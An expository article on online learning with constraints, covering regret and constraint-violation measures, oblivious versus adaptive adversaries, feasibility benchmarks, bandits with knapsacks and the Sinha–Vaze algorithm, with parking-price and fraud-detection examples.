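# Oblivious adversaries, adaptive adversaries and decision-dependent constraints in online learning

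## How online learning with constraints works and how it is scored

Online learning is a branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that make decisions one after another and adjust as results come in. A conventional algorithm learns from a training set and is then tested, whereas an online learner is scored on every decision while it learns from the results. The field assumes very little about where the data come from. They may follow no statistical law, and an opponent may even choose them to do the learner as much harm as possible. Orabona's standard textbook, *Online Learning* (2019), therefore calls whatever generates the data "the adversary", although in practice it may be the weather, a market or a crowd of users.

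Many such decisions have limits. An advertiser has a budget, and a battery lasts longer if its operator does not drain it too deeply. In constrained online learning, the learner has to respect such limits but often finds out what they were only after it has acted. Researchers prove bounds on regret, which is how much more the learner lost than it had to, and on violation, which is how far it overstepped the limits. How much these bounds guarantee depends a good deal on where the constraints come from.

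### The rounds of the game

Suppose a city sets the hourly price for parking on one block and revises it every quarter. It wants parking to be cheap, but it also wants drivers to be able to find a free space at any time, so cars should fill no more than 80% of the spaces. Each quarter is a round, the price is the action, the loss is the price in dollars, and the occupancy limit is the constraint.

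In general the game lasts T rounds, and the learner knows from the start a set X of possible actions. Sinha and Vaze, in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, use the protocol that has become usual. In each round t:

1. The learner picks an action x_t from X.
2. The learner then sees a loss function f_t and a constraint function g_t.
3. It pays f_t(x_t). The action was allowed if g_t(x_t) ≤ 0, and it broke the constraint if g_t(x_t) > 0.

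Because g_t arrives after the action, no learner can guarantee satisfying it every time. The learner knows the set X, however, and always chooses its actions from it. For example, *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022) models parking on a real block in San Francisco and limits prices to between $0 and $8 an hour, the maximum in the city's pricing pilot. If a round brings several constraints, the learner can replace them with their maximum, which is at most zero exactly when all of them are.

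In step 2 the learner sees each whole function, not just its value at x_t, so it can then work out what any other action would have scored under that round's functions.

The theory makes some assumptions about the sets and functions involved. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. The set's diameter D is the greatest distance between two of its points, which is 8 for the parking prices. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function is bowl-shaped or flat, so a learner can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. A function has Lipschitz constant L if it changes by at most L when the action moves by one unit. Online learning with a convex set and convex losses is called online convex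 optimization.

### Learning by small steps

Orabona gives an example in which an obvious strategy, playing whatever action would have been best over the rounds so far, does badly. The actions are the numbers from −1 to 1, and the losses are −0.5x in the first round and then x, −x, x, −x and so on. From the second round onwards, the best past action is always the end of the range with the highest loss in the current round, so the strategy loses 1 each time. Playing 0 throughout would have lost nothing.

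Online gradient descent avoids this by moving only a little at a time. The gradient of f_t at x_t is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learner takes a step of size η (the learning rate) in the opposite direction, and if the step has carried it outside X it goes to the nearest point of X. This last operation is called projection. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η∇f_t(x_t)).

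The guarantee has a short proof. Take any fixed action u in X and follow the learner's distance from it. Projection never increases that distance, and convexity links the gradient to the difference in loss, which gives

‖x_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖x_t − u‖² − 2η(f_t(x_t) − f_t(u)) + η²L².

So whenever the learner does much worse than u in some round, it ends that round closer to u. It cannot keep getting closer for ever, since it started at a distance of at most D. Adding up the T inequalities makes the intermediate distances cancel and leaves

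Σ(f_t(x_t) − f_t(u)) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2.

Setting η = D/(L√T) makes the right-hand side equal to DL√T. With D = 8 and L = 1, as in the parking example, the learner's total excess is at most $80 over 100 rounds, or 80 cents a round. Over 10,000 rounds it is at most $800, or 8 cents a round. Such a bound is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so the average excess it allows per round tends to zero. The argument assumes no pattern in the losses, and Orabona proves that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

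San Francisco's parking meters follow a very similar rule. According to SFMTA's *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, about every three months the city's transport agency raises the hourly rate by $0.25 on blocks where average occupancy is above 80%, lowers it by $0.25 where occupancy is below 60%, and leaves it unchanged in between. If occupancy falls linearly as the price rises, this rule amounts to online gradient descent on the distance between occupancy and the target range. The slope of that distance with respect to price has a constant size outside the range and is zero inside it, so each step is either $0.25 or zero.

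### Counting regret and violation

The bound above compares the learner with any fixed action in X. Once there are constraints, the comparison should be with an action that respects them. Static regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action allowed in every round:

Static regret is the learner's total loss, Σ f_t(x_t), minus the smallest total loss, Σ f_t(x), of any fixed x in X that satisfies g_t(x) ≤ 0 in all T rounds.

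The action that attains this minimum is the benchmark. It has the advantage of being chosen with knowledge of the future, but it must stay the same in every round.

Two scores for violation are common. Long-term violation is the sum Σ g_t(x_t), so safe rounds can offset unsafe ones. Cumulative constraint violation prevents this by adding only the positive parts, Σ max(g_t(x_t), 0). The names vary between papers. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Memory and Predictions* (Abdullah, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2026) uses them as defined here, but *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) calls the first sum "cumulative constraint violation" and the second "hard".

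An example with four quarters of parking-meter prices is enough to contrast the two scores. Suppose that demand for parking, as a percentage of available spaces, falls by 10 points for every dollar added to the price. The constraint function is then demand at a price of zero, minus 10 times the price in dollars, minus 80.

| Quarter | Demand at a price of zero | Price charged | Occupancy | g_t(x_t) | Positive part |
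|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | $2 | 90% | +10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | $4 | 60% | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | $3 | 90% | +10 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | $3 | 70% | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | $12 | | −10 | 20 |

The long-term violation is −10, so by that score the city stayed under its limit. The cumulative violation is 20, and the block was too full in half of the quarters.

The right score depends on what the constraint represents. If it represents an energy budget, energy saved in one round is available in the next, so the plain sum is the right score. The plain sum is misleading for parking, because a driver who found no space in the first quarter gains nothing from the empty ones in the second. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) makes the general point that a bound on the plain sum is useful only where the constraint is cumulative by nature, because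 one round with a large margin can offset violations in many others.

The plain sum is popular partly because it can reduce computation. Projection is quick for simple shapes such as a ball, but for a complicated set it can be a hard optimization problem, and gradient descent has to solve it in every round. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, proposed projecting onto a simple ball around the true set and requiring only that the constraints hold in the long run. Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, objected that safe rounds could then cancel unsafe ones, and replaced each g by its positive part. In their toy experiment, the earlier algorithm swung back and forth across the boundary, while theirs followed it closely. *Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments and its Application to Resource Allocation*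 (2020) reports runs of this experiment with up to 20,000 rounds, averaged over ten random sequences. The earlier algorithm's violation was very high when only the positive parts counted and very small when rounds could cancel.

Even the stricter score does not distinguish many small violations from one large one. A cumulative violation of 100 points over 10,000 rounds could mean 0.01 points in every round or 100 points in a single round. Yuan and Lamperski therefore also bounded the sum of the squared positive parts, which gives large violations more weight. On that score, two violations of 10 points count as 200 and one of 20 points counts as 400.

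Regret and violation have to be read together, because an algorithm can lower its regret by breaking the constraint. In the table, the lowest price that would have been allowed in all four quarters is $4, because of the high demand in the third. Charging $4 every quarter would have come to $16, and the city's prices came to $12, so its static regret is −$4. The regret is negative because the city charged less than $4 in three quarters, and in two of them the low price overfilled the block. In the longer runs of the toy experiment, a third algorithm also had lower regret partly because it broke the constraint most of the time.

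### Feasibility and Slater's condition

Static regret is defined only if at least one action x in X is allowed in every round, meaning g_t(x) ≤ 0 for all t. This is called the feasibility assumption. In the table, any price from $4 to $8 qualifies. If a street festival had raised demand at a price of zero to 170 in one quarter, even a price of $8 would have left the block 90% full. No fixed price would have been allowed in every quarter, so the benchmark would not exist.

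Some theorems need a stronger assumption called Slater's condition, which is that one action satisfies every constraint with a margin. Formally, there is an s in X and a number δ > 0 such that g_t(s) ≤ −δ in every round. In the table, a price of $5 meets the condition with a margin of 10 points. Neely and Yu (2017) rely on the condition in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* and consider it natural where the learner can choose to do nothing. For instance, a transmitter that sends no power stays well inside any power limit.

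Sinha and Vaze object to Slater's condition for two reasons. First, it excludes constraint functions that never go below zero, such as the positive part of a constraint. A researcher who uses positive parts to stop safe rounds from cancelling unsafe ones therefore cannot simply apply a method whose proof requires a margin. Second, bounds proved under the condition usually contain a factor of 1/δ, often hidden in the notation. For example, Yu and colleagues cite an earlier bound on long-term violation, for constraints drawn at random, that grows as √T/δ. If the margin δ shrinks from 10 points to 1, this bound becomes ten times as large, and the condition doesn't limit how small the margin can be.

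### Where the constraints come from

So far the constraint functions have simply arrived, one per round. At the parking meter they could arise in at least three ways.

Suppose the council has set occupancy limits in advance for each of the next forty quarters, perhaps a lower one every December, and demand follows the calendar. The person who sets the price may not know the schedule, but no price can change it. This is called an oblivious adversary, which Abdullah and colleagues describe as one whose functions are all determined at the start but hidden from the learner.

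An official may instead reset the limit each quarter after looking at past prices. A run of low prices might lead the official to tighten the limit from 80% to 75%. The learner now faces an adaptive adversary, one who reacts to the learner's choices, so different prices would have led to different limits.

The constraint can also move without anyone resetting it, because drivers respond to the price. The opening example included part of that response, since each extra dollar removes 10 points of demand, but drivers also form habits. *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of parking, where people reconsider whether to park and for how long, and so change the data used to build the constraint. The paper describes this effect with a distribution map, a rule that assigns to each decision the data it produces.

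Suppose demand at a price of zero is 130, minus 5 for every dollar the meters have been charging, because regular users find other ways to travel. If the city charges $4, that demand is 110 and the block is 70% full. Under the constraint function recorded that quarter, $3 would have been allowed, with occupancy at exactly 80%. If the city then lowers the price to $3 and keeps it there, some regular users return, demand at a price of zero rises to 115, and the block ends up 85% full.

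This matters for the scores because violation depends only on what happened, while regret also depends on what would have happened at another price. The city can measure violation by counting the cars at the price it charged, but to compute regret it needs the cost of a price it did not charge. If the schedule was written beforehand, the recorded functions give that cost correctly, because they would have been the same at any price. If an official or the drivers react to the price, the functions would have been different at another price, but static regret still uses the recorded ones. Policy regret instead uses the costs that would have followed if the learner had played the other action throughout.

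If the city in the last example always charges $4, its static regret is $1 a quarter, because the benchmark is $3. But $3 would have broken the limit. Once drivers have adjusted, the lowest price that keeps the block at 80% is about $3.33, so the city overcharged by only about 67 cents.

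## Constraints fixed in advance and the benchmarks they allow

An oblivious adversary chooses the whole list of functions, (f_1, g_1) to (f_T, g_T), before the first round. Since f_t and g_t do not depend on the learner's earlier actions x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, a learner that had acted differently would have faced the same functions. A guarantee against this adversary must hold for every possible list, including one written by someone who has read the learner's program. Learners in this setting often randomize, because even that person cannot predict the random draws. They assign a probability to each action and draw an action from the resulting distribution, called a mixture.

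Against an oblivious adversary, static regret equals policy regret, so the only remaining choice is the benchmark. Static regret compares the learner with a fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round. A natural alternative requires only that the action satisfy Σ g_t(x) ≤ 0, so the benchmark, too, can offset violations in some rounds with slack in others.

The choice of benchmark can change the sign of the regret. Over the four quarters in the parking example, the city's static regret was −$4. A fixed price of $2.75 would have kept average occupancy at or below 80%, and the city's regret against that benchmark was +$1.

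### A benchmark no learner can match

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that a learner cannot always meet the constraint on average and also match the best mixture of actions that does so. Their counterexample has two actions and two kinds of round. It uses rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed, and a penalty that corresponds to g_t, so the average penalty should not exceed zero.

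| | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Safe action | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

If at most half of the rounds are hard, the benchmark plays the risky action throughout and earns 1 a round, because the easy rounds make up for the hard ones. If a larger share q is hard, it can play the risky action only with probability 1/(2q), and it earns 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q a round. For example, when three quarters of the rounds are hard, the probability is 2/3 and the reward is 5/12, or about 0.42 a round.

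The opponent in the worked example reacts to the learner. It sends hard rounds while the learner's share of risky actions is above three quarters, then sends an equal number of easy rounds. If that share never drops to three quarters, the hard rounds continue forever and the learner breaks the constraint. Otherwise, this cycle of hard and easy rounds repeats indefinitely. At the end of each cycle, half of all rounds have been hard, so the benchmark has earned an average of 1 per round. The learner has played the risky action in at most 7/8 of the rounds and has earned an average of at most 7/8 per round.

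The same game defeats a learner even when the opponent cannot react. Consider two lists that both begin with T/2 hard rounds:

- On the first list, the other T/2 rounds are all easy. The benchmark earns 1 a round, and the learner can match it only by playing the risky action almost every time.
- On the second list, the author has tossed a coin before play began to decide whether each remaining round is easy or hard. About three quarters of all rounds are hard, and the benchmark earns about 0.42 a round.

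The learner cannot tell the lists apart during the first half, so it has to play the risky action in almost every round of that half. By the halfway point, its reward and its total penalty are both about T/2. If the list is the second one, the risky action adds nothing to the penalty on average from then on, and only the safe action reduces it. The learner therefore has to play safe in nearly all the remaining rounds, losing an average of 1/2 per round. It finishes with a reward of about T/2 − T/4 = T/4, or 0.25 per round, and its regret is about T/6, which grows linearly with T.

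So the obstacle is that the learner doesn't know the future, and it arises even when the opponent doesn't react to the learner's choices. The more general proof by Mannor and colleagues also uses blocks of rounds in an order fixed beforehand, but it requires the learner to meet the constraint at the end of each block as well.

The difficulty comes from constraints that depend on both the action and the round. If the penalty depends only on the learner's action, or only on the opponent's, the learner can attain the best mixture on average, provided it can always find a mixture that meets the constraint.

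### What remains attainable

Mannor and colleagues also showed that, in the long run, a learner can always meet the constraint and earn at least the convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight. This is the highest convex curve that nowhere rises above the benchmark's reward. In the example, the benchmark's reward stays at 1 until the share q of hard rounds reaches one half and then falls to 0, so the convex hull is the straight line 1 − q. When there is a single constraint, no higher continuous curve is attainable.

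In their strategy, the learner forecasts the chance that each round will be hard before playing it, and then plays the best mixture that would satisfy the constraint if the forecast were right. The forecasts have to be calibrated, so about 70% of the rounds with a forecast of 70% must turn out to be hard.

Under this strategy, the learner loses the bulge because it meets the constraint separately within each group of forecasts, leaving the slack from the easy rounds unused. Suppose half the rounds are hard and the forecasts are perfect. In the easy rounds, the learner plays the risky action and earns 1. In the hard rounds, it plays each action half the time, which meets the constraint, and earns 0. It averages 1/2, exactly the value on the straight line. The benchmark earns 1 because it uses the slack from the easy rounds to cover the hard ones.

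The convex hull is an exact answer, but it is hard to use as a target. It depends on the whole table of rewards and penalties, and in 2009 Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way to produce calibrated forecasts. Most later work has weakened the benchmark or guaranteed only a fraction of its reward.

### Allowing only actions that are safe in every round

Static regret uses the weaker benchmark, which cannot offset violations in some rounds with slack from others. A learner can keep both its regret against this benchmark and its constraint violation to about √T.

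In the example, a mixture that plays the risky action with probability α has an average penalty of 2α − 1 in a hard round, so it is allowed only if α is at most 1/2. The table compares the three targets by reward per round.

| Share of hard rounds | Best mixture on average | Convex hull | Best mixture allowed in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
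| 3/4 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the weaker benchmark earns only half of what a learner could guarantee. It is also sensitive to rare events. One hard round in a million forces the benchmark to halve its use of the risky action in every round, which lowers its reward from 1 to about 1/2. A learner can then have low regret against this benchmark and still earn far less than it could have.

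As with the choice of violation score, this matters less for parking than for an energy budget, where the benchmark has to follow a rule that the operator never had to follow. In *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues object that such a benchmark goes against the basic idea of a long-term constraint.

### Settling for a fraction when there is a budget

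The other option is to keep the strong benchmark and guarantee the learner a fixed share of its reward. The competitive ratio is the benchmark's reward divided by the learner's, so a ratio of 2 means the learner earns half the benchmark's reward.

Budgets are the best-studied case. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) considers a learner that repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms. Each choice brings a reward between 0 and 1 and uses between 0 and 1 unit of each of d resources. The learner sees the outcome only for the arm it chose (bandit feedback). Play stops when a resource runs out, so the learner cannot exceed a budget and make up for it later. One arm gives no reward and uses no resources. The adversary is oblivious, and the benchmark is the best fixed mixture of arms.

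A small example from the paper shows why sublinear regret is impossible. It has 100 rounds, a budget of 50 units and two arms, one of which does nothing. Each use of the other arm consumes 1 unit of the budget. That arm's reward is 1/2 per use in the first 50 rounds, and then either 0 in all the remaining rounds or 1 in all of them.

If the reward in the second half is 0, the benchmark uses the arm in every round until the budget runs out, and earns 25. If the reward in the second half is 1, the benchmark does better by using the arm half the time throughout. It then uses the arm about 25 times at a reward of 1/2 and about 25 times at a reward of 1, for a total of about 37.5.

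The learner must choose how much to spend in the first half before it knows which case it is in. If it spends s units, it earns s/2 in the bad case and s/2 + (50 − s) in the good one. Its best choice is s = 40, which earns 20 out of 25 in the bad case and 30 out of 37.5 in the good one, a ratio of 5/4 in both. Any other choice would lower its share in one of the two cases, the good one if it spends more and the bad one if it spends less. Every amount in the example grows in proportion to T, so the regret does too.

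The ratio gets worse with more phases. In the paper's main construction, the game has T/B phases of B rounds each, where B is the budget. The arm's reward rises from phase to phase, then drops to zero for good at a point the learner does not know. The learner has to spread its budget over all the phases in case the rewards keep rising, while the benchmark is set with knowledge of when the drop occurs. Ignoring smaller terms, the ratio is at least half the natural logarithm of T/B, which is about 2.3 with 100 phases and 4.6 with 10,000. The bound holds even if the learner sees each round's rewards and costs before it chooses, so late feedback is not the cause.

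Immorlica and colleagues nearly match this bound with an algorithm whose ratio is of order log T for a fixed number of resources. It runs two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses arms, and the other chooses a resource and penalizes the first for using it, so the second gains most by picking the resource that is being used up fastest. The right size for the penalty depends on the benchmark's total reward, which is unknown in advance, so the algorithm guesses it by picking at random from about log T values, each double the last, between √T and T. The guess is roughly right with probability about 1/log T, which is why the ratio contains a logarithm.

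A fixed mixture of arms is a compromise benchmark. The best plan that may switch arms at any time is too strong. If an arm yields reward during only one phase and the learner does not know which, the ratio of the plan's reward to the learner's can reach T/B² for budgets B below √T, which is 100 when T is 10,000 and B is 10. The best single arm is an uninteresting benchmark because a learner can achieve a ratio of order K by picking one arm at random and sticking with it.

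### Large budgets

The logarithm disappears if the budget grows in proportion to the length of the game. With B = ρT, where ρ is the budget per round, the construction above has only 1/ρ phases, however large T becomes.

*Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer, 2023) proved a ratio of 1/ρ in this case, apart from an error of order √T up to logarithmic factors. This answered a question that Immorlica and colleagues had left open. The ratio is plausible because a learner that knew the best action could play it with probability ρ and otherwise do nothing. No action uses more than 1 unit of the budget, so the learner would use at most about ρ per round. Its budget would last, and it would collect a share ρ of that action's reward. The learner does not know the best action, but it can learn to do about as well as this mixture.

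The small example has a budget of half a unit per round, which guarantees half the benchmark's reward, although a learner facing only that example's two lists could secure 80%. A budget of a tenth of a unit per round guarantees a tenth of the benchmark's reward. "Constant" means that this share does not shrink as the game gets longer, but it may still be small.

### Constraints that can recover

A budget only shrinks as money is spent, but under other constraints a good decision creates slack for later. For example, if an advertiser requires a minimum return on its spending, a bargain today leaves room for a more expensive purchase tomorrow. Castiglioni and colleagues study general constraints of this kind, with rewards between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1.

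Their guarantee depends on a feasibility parameter, again written ρ. It is the largest margin by which one fixed mixture satisfies every constraint in every round:

ρ = max_ξ min_{t,i} (−g_{t,i}(ξ)).

Here ξ is a mixture, i indexes the constraints, and g_{t,i}(ξ) is the average value of constraint i in round t when the learner draws its action from ξ. If ρ is positive, Slater's condition holds with margin ρ. In the game with risky and safe actions, ρ is 1, because the safe action has a penalty of −1 in every round.

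Castiglioni and colleagues guarantee at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward, minus an error of about √T/ρ, with long-term constraint violation of about √T/ρ. The benchmark is the strong one, which only has to meet the constraints on average. The guarantee also holds against adversaries that react to past play.

The fraction comes from blending two mixtures. Give weight ρ/(1 + ρ) to the benchmark and weight 1/(1 + ρ) to the mixture with margin ρ. The benchmark can break a constraint by at most 1 in any round, so the blend's constraint value is at most

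ρ/(1 + ρ) × 1 − 1/(1 + ρ) × ρ = 0.

The blend is therefore allowed in every round, and it earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the benchmark's reward because no reward is negative. So the guarantee of a fraction of that reward depends on a mixture that is safe in every round, as the weaker benchmark does.

A margin of 0.25 guarantees a share of one fifth, and the largest possible margin, 1, guarantees only one half. The formula agrees with the earlier one for budgets. Once the constraint values are on the same scale, a budget of ρ per round corresponds to a margin of ρ/(1 − ρ), which guarantees a share of ρ.

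A share of the benchmark's reward is harder to interpret than regret. If a firm adds $1 to the reward of every action in every round, regret stays the same, but earning half of the benchmark's total becomes easier. The share is informative only if zero reward has a real meaning, such as no sales.

### Best of both worlds

Practitioners seldom know whether constraints are adversarial. If the constraints instead vary at random around a stable average, a guarantee of one fifth of the attainable reward is weaker than necessary. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm gives the stronger guarantee when the data are random and the weaker one when they are not, without requiring advance knowledge of which case applies.

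The algorithm of Castiglioni and colleagues does this for general constraints. If each round's constraints come independently from one fixed distribution, its regret and violation are both of order √T/ρ, up to logarithmic factors, even when the rewards are adversarial. It first weighs reward against violation. If the accumulated violation passes a threshold, it works only on reducing the violation for the remaining rounds. When rewards and constraints are both random, it almost never enters this recovery phase.

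The algorithm needs a lower bound on ρ to set the threshold. With random constraints, it can estimate one from the first √T rounds. This estimate is unreliable when an adversary chooses the constraints, because the margin may be wide at the start and narrow at the end.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, remove the need to know ρ. They guarantee a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the reward of the best action, even when that action is chosen without regard to the constraints. They also prove that no learner with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger share, even against an oblivious adversary.

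The title of Bernasconi and colleagues' paper refers to a weakness of regret, which is that a learner can keep it low and still break the constraint in a large share of rounds. Suppose that, in a game of T rounds, one action gives a reward of 1 in each round of the first third and another does so in the second third. In the last third both give no reward and break the constraint. A third action always satisfies the constraint but never gives a reward. A learner that plays the first action and switches to the second after T/3 rounds gets T/3 ahead of every fixed action. It can then use up this lead by playing an action that breaks the constraint throughout the final third. Its regret over the whole game never becomes positive, yet its violation grows in proportion to T. Bernasconi and colleagues prevent this by building their method from algorithms that keep regret low over every stretch of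 the game as well as over the whole.

### Constraints that change only a little

These results leave a gap. A few altered rounds are enough to move a problem from the random case to the adversarial one, and the guarantee drops from nearly all of the benchmark's reward to a fraction of it. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, replace this drop with a gradual decline. (MABs are multi-armed bandits, problems in which the learner chooses among arms.)

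Their measure is the corruption C, the total distance over all rounds between the average constraint values and the single fixed set of values that fits them best. If the average is the same in every round, C = 0. In the game with risky and safe actions, the risky action's penalty is −1 in half the rounds and +1 in the other half. Any fixed value between these differs from the penalty by an average of 1 per round, so C = T. C does not depend on the losses, which may change arbitrarily.

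The learner does not need to know C. If it sees the constraint values of every arm after each round, its regret against the strong benchmark and its violation are both of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because when C is as large as T the bound is linear in T and therefore trivial.

The algorithm keeps a set of mixtures that appear to satisfy the constraints, based on the average of the observations so far and with some allowance for chance. Corruption can push the benchmark out of this set, especially in early rounds, but at round t the set still contains a blend that gives the benchmark weight ρ/(ρ + 2C/t). This weight approaches 1 as t grows, and the lost reward totals about C/ρ times a logarithmic factor.

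The results require some mixture of arms to satisfy every constraint strictly in every round. If the learner sees only the constraint values of the arm it played, a single arm must do this. In that case violation is still of order √T + C, but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. With C = 100 and T = 10,000, C√T equals the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative. If the learner extends the initial trial period to try each arm about T^{3/4} times, then with C of order √T both regret and violation are of order T^{3/4}, again up to logarithms.

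Stradi and colleagues use the stricter score, cumulative constraint violation, but apply it to the mixture's average constraint value rather than to the arm the learner draws. A mixture that exceeds the limit by 0.5 half the time and stays 0.5 below it otherwise therefore has zero violation. The benchmark itself may be such a mixture, so if every draw counted, even a learner that always played the benchmark could have violation proportional to T.

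It is still unknown whether the extra factor of √T is unavoidable when the learner sees results only for the arm it chooses. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some loss is unavoidable. Under their conjecture, when C is of order √T, a learner that keeps violation to √T on one problem would have to suffer regret of a higher order than √T on another.

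## How a learner keeps regret and violation low at once

A learner can compete with the best fixed action allowed in every round, but no learner can always match a benchmark that only has to meet the constraint on average. Before 2024, the best algorithms that did not rely on Slater's condition had regret of about √T, but their cumulative constraint violation grew as T^{3/4}. Sinha and Vaze then reduced violation to about √T as well, with an algorithm that takes one gradient step and one projection per round.

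### Making each violation more expensive

A learner could combine its two goals by adding a fixed multiple of the constraint function to the loss. If the multiple is too small, the learner ignores the constraint, and if it is too large, a single violation can outweigh all the information the learner has gathered about the losses. Sinha and Vaze start with a small multiple and raise it as violations accumulate.

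Let G be a Lipschitz constant that holds for every loss and constraint function, and let D be the diameter of X. The algorithm first divides both functions by 2GD and sets the negative part of the constraint to zero:

f̃_t = f_t/(2GD) and g̃_t = max(g_t, 0)/(2GD).

Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner plays x_t and sees f_t and g_t.
2. It adds the scaled violation to a running total, Q(t) = Q(t−1) + g̃_t(x_t), which starts at Q(0) = 0.
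3. It forms a surrogate loss, f̂_t(x) = f̃_t(x) + Φ′(Q(t)) g̃_t(x).
4. It takes a gradient step on the surrogate and projects the result onto X, so x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η_t∇f̂_t(x_t)).

The function Φ(q) = exp(λq) − 1, with λ = 1/(2√T), penalizes the running total q. Its slope, Φ′(q) = λ exp(λq), is the weight on the constraint. If G = D = 1 and T = 10,000, this weight starts at 0.005 and doubles with every 277 units of violation. It reaches 1, the weight on the loss, when total violation is about 2,120.

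Because the weight can grow so much, no single learning rate suits the whole game. The algorithm uses a rule called AdaGrad, which shortens the steps as large gradients accumulate:

η_t = D/√(2 Σ_{τ≤t} ‖∇f̂_τ(x_τ)‖²).

With these steps, the learner's regret on the surrogate losses is at most √2·D times the square root of the sum of the squared gradient sizes.

### One inequality for both scores

Take any fixed action u that is allowed in every round. Since Φ is convex, its increase in round t is at most its slope at the new total times the amount added:

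Φ(Q(t)) − Φ(Q(t−1)) ≤ Φ′(Q(t)) g̃_t(x_t).

Now add the difference in scaled loss, f̃_t(x_t) − f̃_t(u), to both sides. The right-hand side becomes f̂_t(x_t) − f̃_t(u). Because u is allowed, g̃_t(u) = 0, so f̃_t(u) equals f̂_t(u) and

Φ(Q(t)) − Φ(Q(t−1)) + f̃_t(x_t) − f̃_t(u) ≤ f̂_t(x_t) − f̂_t(u).

This line uses the feasibility assumption. If u violated the constraint in round t, we would have to add the term Φ′(Q(t)) g̃_t(u) to the right-hand side, and its weight Φ′(Q(t)) can grow exponentially.

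Adding up the first t rounds gives

Φ(Q(t)) + R_t ≤ R̂_t,

where R_t is the scaled regret against u and R̂_t is the regret on the surrogate losses. The surrogate's gradient in round τ has size at most (1 + Φ′(Q(τ)))/(2D). Since Q never falls, the weight is largest in the latest round, and AdaGrad's guarantee becomes

R̂_t ≤ √t + Φ′(Q(t))√t.

Substituting the exponential penalty and using λ√t ≤ 1/2 leaves

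R_t + ½ exp(λQ(t)) ≤ √t + 1.

Both bounds follow from this inequality. The exponential is positive, so R_t is at most √t + 1, and undoing the scaling gives

regret ≤ 2GD(√t + 1) after every round t.

For violation, note that two actions can differ by at most 1/2 in scaled loss, so R_T cannot be below −T/2. Then exp(λQ(T)) is at most 2(1 + 2T), and taking logarithms and undoing the scaling gives

violation ≤ 4GD ln(2(1 + 2T))√T.

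The proof makes no assumption about how the opponent picks the functions, so the bounds also hold against one who reacts to past play.

The inequality also limits how far a learner can lower its regret by breaking the constraint. Violation can approach its bound only if regret is far below zero. With G = D = 1 and T = 10,000, a learner whose regret is not negative has violation of at most about 2,120, half the general bound. The reduction is larger for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. For these losses, Sinha and Vaze replace the exponential penalty with a quadratic one and get regret of order log T and violation of order √(T log T). The violation falls to order log T if the worst-case regret is not negative.

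They also dropped the feasibility assumption for the case with no losses, where the learner only tries to satisfy constraints. Suppose some fixed action meets the constraint in total over every stretch of S rounds, though perhaps not in each round. A version of the algorithm with a quadratic penalty then keeps the total violation over any stretch of the game to order √(ST), or S if that is larger. In this total, safe rounds within a stretch can offset unsafe ones.

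### What the bounds guarantee in numbers

The table evaluates the bounds for G = D = 1.

| | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, total | 202 | 2,002 |
| Regret, per round | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Violation, total | 4,240 | 60,800 |
| Violation, per round | 0.42 | 0.061 |

The violation bound is much weaker than the regret bound. An allowed action is never more than D away, so no action can break a constraint by more than GD, which is 1 here. Total violation over 10,000 rounds therefore can't exceed 10,000 whatever the learner does, and the theorem lowers that limit only to about 4,200. Guaranteeing an average of at most 0.01 per round takes about 40,000 rounds for regret and about 60 million for violation.

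The violation bound is uninformative in short games because it exceeds the largest possible violation until about round 1,135, whatever G and D are. A city that changes its parking prices every quarter would take more than 280 years to reach that round.

Part of this weakness is in the algorithm itself. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, the loss is always −x, and the constraint is always x ≤ 1/2. The loss is lowest at x = 1, so the learner moves there and breaks the constraint by 1/2 each round until the weight on the constraint exceeds 1. With T = 10,000, this takes more than 4,200 rounds, and the violation adds up to about 2,120. The logarithm in the bound comes from this delay, since an exponential weight that starts near 1/√T needs a total violation of about √T log T to reach 1.

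Sinha and Vaze tested the algorithm on credit card fraud detection, using a public dataset of 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. The loss measured errors on legitimate transactions, and the constraint required the model to recognize every fraud. The model was a small neural network that started from random weights and learned as the transactions arrived. It reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92, which means a randomly chosen fraud would get a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate transaction about 92% of the time. The theorem does not cover this test, because a neural network's losses are generally not convex.

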